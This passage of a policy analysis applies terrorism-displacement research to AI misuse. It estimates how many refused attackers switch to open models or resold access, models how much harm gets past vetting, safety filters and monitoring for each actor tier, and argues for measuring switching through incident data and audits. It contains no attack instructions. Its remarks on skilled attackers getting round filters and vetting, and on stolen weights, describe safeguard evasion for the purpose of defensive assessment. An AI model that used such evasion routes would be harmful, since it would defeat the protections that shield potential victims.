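Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, pooled the research on these and other measures. They located more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven evaluated a policy with at least moderate rigour. The table gives their average changes in the number of attacks per period, usually three months:

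| Measure | What the studies counted | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Airport screening | Other attacks | +6.8 | 3.7 to 9.8 |
| Airport screening | All of these | −1.0 | −2.9 to 1.0 |
| Protecting embassies and diplomats | All kinds of attack | −0.5 | −2.2 to 1.3 |

Each number is an average over findings, not a total over kinds of attack, so the numbers don't show that terrorists replaced every prevented hijacking with another attack, a switching share of about 100%. If hijackings fall by six while kidnappings and assassinations each rise by two, the average rise is two, but the total rise is four. The categories also overlap, since an assassination may be counted again among attacks that killed someone.

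The seven studies are also not independent. Enders and Sandler worked together on three of them, and most used versions of the same chronology of attacks. None has data after 2000, and Lum and colleagues call the pooling illustrative. The studies are good evidence that some terrorists switched after 1973, but they don't provide a switching share that an analyst could use in a model.

The embassy figure is even harder to interpret. It combines attacks on the protected buildings with attacks of other kinds, so a fall in sieges and a rise in assassinations could cancel out. An average near zero might mean that the walls had no effect, or that they worked and attackers switched to other kinds of attack.

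Counting attacks also leaves out how much harm each one does. If a hijacking killed ten people on average and a kidnapping killed one, replacing six hijackings with six kidnappings would save 54 lives without changing the number of attacks. Switching can also increase the harm. University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* quotes Enders on terrorists' move from small bombs to larger, deadlier ones. An analyst therefore needs to know both how many attackers switch and which attacks they switch to.

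### Cases with little displacement

Attackers can also move to another place. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that only one of the 480 international terrorist attacks on American interests from 1998 to 2000 took place on American soil. Sandler infers that the United States had deflected attacks abroad without making its people and property safe. But the numbers would be the same if most of these groups had always preferred to attack near their own bases.

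Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, used data from 1994 to 2013 to test whether stronger security inside the United States after September 11, 2001 had only moved attacks to American targets abroad. Attacks on those targets fell, as did attacks at home. Hsu and colleagues explain that most foreign groups hostile to the United States are busy with local conflicts, and few can operate far from home.

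The result is evidence against the idea that attackers switched from American targets at home to American targets abroad. They may still have switched to other countries' targets, which the study did not count. The model also treats September 11 as a single turning point, so it cannot separate the effect of airport security from the effects of everything else that changed afterwards, including military action and intelligence work.

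Criminologists have found that protecting one target can also reduce attacks on others, which they call a diffusion of benefits. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, re-examined the effect of metal detectors using a different database and looked only at groups that had attacked aviation before. They found both displacement and diffusion, depending on the kind of attack, target and weapon. This fits Enders and Sandler's finding that incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings.

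Simon Perry and colleagues studied the barrier Israel built to keep out attackers from the West Bank. Suicide bombings, other attacks and deaths all fell, with little if any apparent displacement. In some places, attackers turned to opportunistic attacks that needed less planning.

The results may differ because attackers could find a substitute more easily in some cases than in others. A metal detector stops someone from taking a gun onto an aircraft but does nothing to protect a diplomat's car. By contrast, a barrier obstructs many kinds of attack at once, and a group without a foreign network cannot easily move its campaign to another continent. If this explanation is right, no single switching share applies to every defence, and analysts of AI misuse should ask how easily attackers could find a substitute.

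### Open models and resold access

For much cybercrime, attackers who lose access to a commercial AI model have close substitutes. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The agency attributed attackers' falling costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

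The NCSC's account identifies the routes attackers use but not how they came to use them. Suppose investigators find 100 attackers using open models. Ten switched to them after a commercial service refused their requests, and the other 90 chose them from the start because they were cheap. If the service refused 12 attackers in all, 83% of them switched, but if it refused 40, the share was 25%. Investigators who see only the 100 cannot tell which is true, because the attackers who gave up after being refused are not among them.

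Unlike an attacker who switches models, one who buys resold access is still using the developer's model, perhaps through an account that passed every check. A developer that counted only the applicants it had turned away would therefore overestimate how much misuse it had prevented.

Developers also see only part of any switch. A company can see what users were doing when it closed their accounts, but it usually cannot see what they do next on a competitor's service, and it cannot see what they do with downloaded weights on their own computers.

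How much attackers lose by switching to an open model depends on the task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. In OpenAI's tests before its August 2025 release, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on practical biology questions. The gap was much wider on the simulated company network in 2026, where the open Kimi K3 completed the attack far less often than the best public model.

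Attackers who exploit familiar weaknesses may not need the best model. CeSIA estimates that low-skill attacks account for 73% of the harm AI will add. These are the attacks for which a cheap open model is most likely to be good enough.

The lag also means that restricting a closed model may delay harm instead of preventing it. Suppose refused attackers would have done 12 units of harm a year with the model, and an equally good open model appears after nine months. If they have no useful substitute before then and all switch afterwards, the restriction prevents nine units of harm in total. The delay is still valuable, especially if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the new models can find.

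### One exposure figure for every attacker

CeSIA represents access with an exposure multiplier, the harm AI adds under a given release condition divided by the harm it would add as a public service. Dividing the $1 billion limit by the $67.9 billion in harm that public access would add each year gives the target multiplier of about 1.5%.

That target applies to the share of harm that remains, not the share of misusers who get in. In the earlier example of 90 novices and ten experts, vetting that kept out every novice but no experts would cut the number of attackers by 90% and the harm by less than 0.2%. A company that reported only the first figure would seem much closer to the target than it was.

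Anterola and colleagues allow for such differences in their detailed calculation, which has a separate multiplier for each of the five actor tiers:

| Release condition | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier | Harm added by AI per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
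| Vetted customers | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

They assume that the share of harm that gets past vetting is 90 times as large for the highest tier of attackers as for the lowest, because a state can set up a convincing front company and a novice cannot. For safety filters, they assume that a smaller share gets through from the highest tier than from the lowest. That could be right if filters concentrate on the most dangerous requests, but skilled attackers are probably also better at getting round them.

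All these multipliers are assumptions without a cited source, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. Moving from filters to vetting cuts the estimated harm more than a hundredfold, from far above the target to safely below it, but this result depends on numbers that the paper does not measure.

The result for vetted customers is particularly sensitive to the multiplier for the middle tier, the skilled groups that attack large companies. That multiplier is assumed to be 0.9%. If the other multipliers are right, the total passes $1 billion once it exceeds 4.7%. A vetting system could therefore exclude 95% of the harm from these groups and almost all the harm from novices, and still miss the $1 billion target.

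Attackers in the highest tiers hardly affect the total, but only because CeSIA assumes that AI adds very little to the harm they do. Its figures for those tiers describe less skilled newcomers who attempt difficult attacks and mostly fail. If AI instead helped existing expert groups and raised the harm from the two highest tiers by a fifth, or $18 billion, vetted access would leave about $1.4 billion of added harm a year, most of it from attackers who are good at passing the checks.

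Anterola and colleagues also break each multiplier into parts:

Exposure = access × capability kept × rate of use × chance of escaping detection + leakage

Suppose a tenth of attackers get access, the restricted version keeps 80% of the model's useful ability, usage limits halve the number of attempts, and monitoring misses a fifth of the remaining attempts. Exposure is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.008 of the level under public release. If leaks, such as stolen accounts, add 0.002, the total is 0.01, or 1%.

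The breakdown shows a developer where to look for improvements, but multiplying averages gives too low a figure if the attackers who pass vetting most easily also escape monitoring most often.

Even a small chance of a leak can account for most of the expected harm from a model restricted to vetted customers. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone stole the weights and published them, the expected harm for that year would be 0.99 × $0.32 billion + 0.01 × $135.8 billion, or about $1.7 billion. The harm could also continue in later years, since a developer can close an account but, as Zhang notes, cannot recall downloaded weights.

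### When refused attackers use another model

Even a correct exposure multiplier covers only the harm done with one developer's model. Let H be the harm attackers would do with public access to that model and e the exposure that remains. Let s be the switching share among the attackers who lose access, and k the harm they do with a substitute as a fraction of what they would have done with the original. If switching is equally common among attackers who would do much harm and those who would do little:

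Harm through the developer's model = e × H

Total harm = e × H + (1 − e) × s × k × H

CeSIA's own figures suggest a value for k, since the $49.9 billion of harm a year from its older, weaker model is 73% of $67.9 billion. Suppose the developer meets the 1.5% target and those who switch use a model no better than that older one:

| Share of refused attackers who switch | Harm through the developer's model | Total harm added by AI | Harm the restriction prevents |
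|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $66.9 billion |
| 25% | $1.0 billion | $13.3 billion | $54.6 billion |
| 50% | $1.0 billion | $25.6 billion | $42.3 billion |
| 100% | $1.0 billion | $50.2 billion | $17.7 billion |

The developer meets the target in every row, although total added harm varies fiftyfold across the rows. Even if the developer withdrew the model, the total would pass $1 billion once 2% of attackers switched. So 1.5% could serve as a standard for one company's safeguards, but a government could not rely on it to keep total added harm below $1 billion.

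In the last row, the restriction still prevents billions of dollars of harm because the substitute is weaker. If an equally capable model were available to everyone, k would be 1, and the restriction would prevent no harm if every attacker switched.

### One developer's harm and everyone's

Suppose there are 100 attackers and two developers. Each attacker does 1 unit of harm with developer A's model or 0.8 units with developer B's weaker one. At first, 60 use A's model and 40 use B's, perhaps because B charges less. If either developer vets its users, it keeps out every attacker, and those who lose access switch to the other model if they can.

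| Who vets users | Harm through A's model | Harm through B's model | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 32 | 92 |
| Only A | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Only B | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only A vets its users, the harm on its own record falls by 60 units, but total harm falls by only 12. If only B vets its users, its own record also improves, but total harm rises by 8 units because the attackers move to the stronger model. If both vet their users, they prevent all 92 units. Judging each company's safeguards separately would therefore make them look nearly useless or even harmful.

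A company needs to estimate how much harm people do with its own model to check whether its safeguards work and to decide where to improve them. It also needs to estimate the change in total harm before it chooses between release plans, since a safeguard that only moves attackers to a competitor may not justify the burden on legitimate users. Because the two estimates serve different purposes, a company that reports a small change in total harm should also report the harm people do with its model.

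The change in total harm is hard to estimate because it depends on what competitors do. Zhang notes that estimates of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. In the example, releasing A's model without vetting users adds 12 units of harm if B's model is open to everyone, but 100 if B vets its users.

A government needs to know the total harm and how it would change if a rule applied to every developer, including those whose models people have already downloaded. If a third model with public weights let each attacker do 0.5 units of harm, vetting by both A and B would still leave 50 units. The government could then compare extending the vetting rule with helping potential victims protect themselves, which works whichever model an attacker uses.

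Sandler describes a similar problem between countries. Each can spend money to push terrorists towards its neighbours, so together they may spend too much on deflecting attacks and too little on stopping them. AI developers have a weaker incentive to deflect attackers, because vetting also drives away customers, but each still controls only its own part of the total risk. Anterola and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's acknowledgement that its framework will protect society effectively only if other developers offer similar protection. They also observe that California's AI law penalises a company for failing to follow its own framework, but not for failing to meet an industry-wide standard.

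### Data that would measure the switching share

Researchers could repeat Enders and Sandler's analysis with AI models in place of kinds of attack. They would need the dates when developers changed their safeguards and regular counts of attacks, broken down by the model used. If attacks with one model fell after a change and attacks with others rose, the size of the rise would help them estimate how many attackers had switched. They would have to allow for general growth in AI-assisted crime and follow the counts for a year or more, because an open substitute may take that long to appear.

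Incident reports could supply the counts if they recorded which model the attacker used, how the attacker got access, and whether another service had already refused them access. Anterola and colleagues expect the incident reporting required by the EU's AI Act and California's law to improve their estimates. Reports should also record the damage, so analysts can tell whether attackers do less harm after switching.

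Developers could learn more by comparing records of closed accounts, with suitable privacy protections. Suppose one developer closes the accounts of 1,000 people for misuse, and 200 of them open accounts with a competitor within three months. If 50 of 1,000 similar users whose accounts stayed open also did so, the closures probably caused about 150 people to move, or 15%. The true share would be higher if others had moved to downloaded weights, because neither company could see those moves.

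Measuring exposure requires separate tests for each actor tier. Anterola and colleagues want independent auditors to find out how often identity checks accept people they should reject, how often misuse escapes monitoring, how often attackers take over legitimate accounts, and how well developers protect their weights. Auditors could, for example, have testers with the resources of a middle-tier group apply for access. If vetting alone had to achieve CeSIA's 0.9% for that tier, the auditors would need to see more than 330 such applicants rejected in a row to be 95% confident that the acceptance rate was that low.

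A rough estimate of the share of attackers who switch takes far less data. If investigators followed 100 attackers who had lost access and found that 20 had switched, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 29%. If the 100 were typical, that would be precise enough to choose between protecting X and splitting the effort. But attackers whom investigators can follow may be less skilled than those who escape them, and so less able to switch.
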